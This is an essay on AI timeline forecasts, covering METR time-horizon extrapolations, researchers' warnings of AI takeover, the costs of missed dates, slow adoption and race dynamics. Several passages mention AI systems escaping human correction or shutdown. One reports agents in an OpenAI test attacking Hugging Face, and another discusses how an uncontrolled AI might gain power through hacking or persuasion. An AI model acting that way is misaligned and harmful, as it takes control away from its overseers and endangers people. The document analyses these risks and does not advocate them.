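The calculation starts from the length of task that models complete with 80% success, with an assumed doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the length grows about 3.3-fold a year. A 5,000-fold increase takes 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years. Seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 is 2030, so the arithmetic is correct.

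The result is a ratio of task lengths, so it is a mistake to call it a ratio of capabilities. METR put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 5.4 minutes, and 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so GPT-4's 80% horizon was roughly a minute. Multiplying a minute by 5,000 gives about 83 hours. The claim therefore means that an AI in 2030 will usually complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two working weeks. That would be a major advance, but a programmer who can manage a two-week project is not 5,000 times as capable as one who can only manage a one-minute job.

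The number also changes with the scale. Ho and colleagues' formula converts a 5,000-fold increase in the time horizon into 2.3 units of ability, which would raise GPT-4's score from 1.6 to 3.9. Someone could call that 2.4 times as capable, but this figure is just as meaningless, because the zero of the index is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the ratio to 1.2.

O'Neill and colleagues caution that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. But even if AI performed as well at work as in METR's tests, the ratio would still compare hours.

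The paper exaggerates what the trend means, but its date is probably too late, because the trend has been faster than the paper assumes. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's release would give a 64-fold increase by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours is already roughly 440 times GPT-4's, although METR changed its tasks in between. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the increase would reach a factor of 5,000 in autumn 2027.

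This error only slightly weakens the paper's main argument. O'Neill and colleagues want societies to treat AI as a commons, cap its use of resources and prefer tools to autonomous agents. Their economic reasons for these policies would be the same if AI improved half as fast.

### Warnings from inside the field

AI researchers have been more willing than campaign groups to give a timeframe. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto in late 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their objectives while people could no longer intervene, correct them or shut them down. Myle reports in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* that Christiano put the chance at about 50% if companies develop AI as fast as possible, and thought meaningful risk could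 begin within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano called these figures subjective judgements and said that no quantitative model or set of similar past cases could settle the probability. They are therefore a different kind of forecast from METR's trend line, although he gave them soon after METR's study of Anthropic appeared. Zvi reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, a demand less tied to dates than his warning.

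Hinton was reportedly preparing a similar warning for government leaders in Dublin, that advanced AI poses a meaningful risk of killing people within about three years. He had earlier thought that AI more intelligent than people was at least a decade away. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

People employed by AI companies have tended to talk about pace. A July 2026 letter by employees is titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and the heads of several companies also spoke of pace in September when they called for slower development. Pace is a convenient focus because someone can think AI is moving too fast for safety research without knowing when it will reach a particular level.

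More than 20 researchers gave a date in a September 2026 paper, the magazine Exame reported. They wrote that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Only some extrapolations suggested this possibility, and the researchers considered those tentative.

Their date of mid-2028 is compatible with METR's figures, depending on how reliable the AI has to be. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it will reach three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, in autumn 2027. Astra's 80% horizon is probably between four and eight hours, and at the same pace it would reach 500 hours between June and November 2028. Mid-2028 therefore fits an 80% success rate at the recent pace, or a lower rate at a slower pace. Neither calculation accounts for research projects whose results nobody can check quickly.

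### What a missed date costs

Campaigners who name a year risk losing credibility when it passes, and their opponents may declare the forecast wrong even sooner. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of an article by Lovely for MIT Technology Review, describes the mood after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. David Sacks, then President Trump's main adviser on AI, said that the doomers' forecasts had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, now effectively disproved.

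That judgement came too early. AI 2027 had placed its decisive events in 2027, and GPT-5 was close to METR's trend. Within about a year, the longest measured time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 40 hours. But Sacks's reaction shows that, in public debate, one underwhelming product can discredit a warning about a later year, especially if the warning's supporters have let people expect a breakthrough sooner.

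A missed date is often weak evidence that the forecaster was wrong. PauseAI's article from about 2024 quotes Kokotajlo as giving a 15% chance of AGI in that year. If the true chance were 15% every year, there would be a 61% chance of three years in a row without AGI and a 20% chance of ten. Most listeners, however, will remember the year without the percentage.

Warnings are clearer when they give probabilities for several dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The first and last dates are 18 years apart, so a campaigner could truthfully quote him to argue for either urgency or patience. Quoting all three makes it clear that AGI by 2027 is a serious possibility and that a later arrival would not refute his forecast.

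Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for certainty leaves no time to prepare. They think there is a strong chance that nobody will know when superintelligence is coming until it is too late for countries to respond. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that people who cannot act while the date is uncertain will never act. In a flyer, PauseAI answers people who expect dangerous AI to be a very long way off with "Let's hope so", and adds that predicting the future is hard.

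Uncertainty does justify some preparation, but the reply doesn't establish how much. Training inspectors or giving ministers the power to shut down a data centre wastes fairly little if superintelligence turns out to be 30 years away. With a worldwide halt, the world could lose decades of medical and economic benefits in that case. The greater the sacrifice demanded, the more a government needs to know about timing, or the more certain it has to be that the danger is real whenever it comes.

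According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview, Ord agrees that work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI has special advantages, because few people do it and society would be least prepared. He also thinks governments still give too little weight to the possibility that it arrives soon. But he thinks it could arrive at any time within a broad range of dates, so he recommends a balanced mix of projects and rejects advising everyone to work only on those that produce results quickly.

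### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology. They argue that it will spread slowly through society, however well it scores on benchmarks, because companies have to reorganise their work around it, regulators have to approve it, and people have to learn when to rely on it.

Alexander accepts much of this and estimates probabilities. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable at work to being used nearly everywhere, but AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will last less than 10. If the length of the gap is independent of when AGI arrives, there is about a 6% chance that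 AGI arrives by 2027 and AI is doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of its arrival.

This is a strong objection to warnings that a steep benchmark trend will soon cause mass unemployment. It is weaker against warnings about loss of control, because some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an OpenAI test, so the attack didn't require customers to adopt them. Similarly, Anthropic's staff can use an unreleased model to speed up research when the rest of the economy has barely adopted the previous one.

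Slow adoption could still limit the damage from an uncontrolled AI, because a system has fewer ways to take power if people have not yet put AI in charge of factories, weapons or banks. How much protection this offers depends on whether such an AI could gain access by hacking or persuasion. Neither benchmark trends nor the history of personal computers shows whether it could.

### Whether talk of speed feeds a race

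A forecast of rapid progress can also encourage the behaviour it warns about. If a government believes that superintelligence is two years away and will give its owner enormous power, it may decide to build it before its rivals do. Investors can see the same trend as a reason to put more money into AI. Lovely describes supporters of faster development who fear that the technology is moving too slowly and that strict regulation could hold it back. A warning about speed may increase their enthusiasm.

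According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish used a version of this argument to defend the company's redactions. But he was concerned about technical details, and Anthropic let METR publish the headline figure of 2. A rival learns little from that figure about how to build better models, but it does learn that the effort might be worthwhile.

Campaigners answer that the race is already under way and that only a common rule can end it. PauseAI calls for a global pause because it thinks no country or company can be expected to give up its competitive advantage for long unless the others do the same. It also wants individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Scher makes a similar case for a global treaty and points out that some plans to keep American companies ahead of China would leave only a couple of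 months to solve all the safety problems.

A treaty would remove much of the incentive to race only once it was in force and countries could check that others were complying. During the negotiations, a very short forecast would still give each side a reason to hurry. Very early dates are also a problem for the campaigners' proposal, because governments are unlikely to negotiate and verify a worldwide halt before the end of 2027. MIRI's researchers try to deal with this by building up to the full agreement in stages. Their proposal is most practical if superintelligence is close enough for countries to want a treaty but they still have time to agree on one.

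### Whether a date changes public opinion

PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause on AI development. These results don't show whether forecasting a nearer date would increase support. People may support a pause for reasons that don't require a forecast, such as distrust of AI companies, fear for their jobs or a desire to protect children.

Isolating the effect of a date requires an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same warning with superintelligence expected in 2028, 2035 or 2060, or with no date, and then ask about their concern and their support for regulation. If support is around two thirds, they would need about 1,400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups. They would also need to ask the same people again some months later, because a near date might raise concern at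 first and then lower trust once the year had passed.
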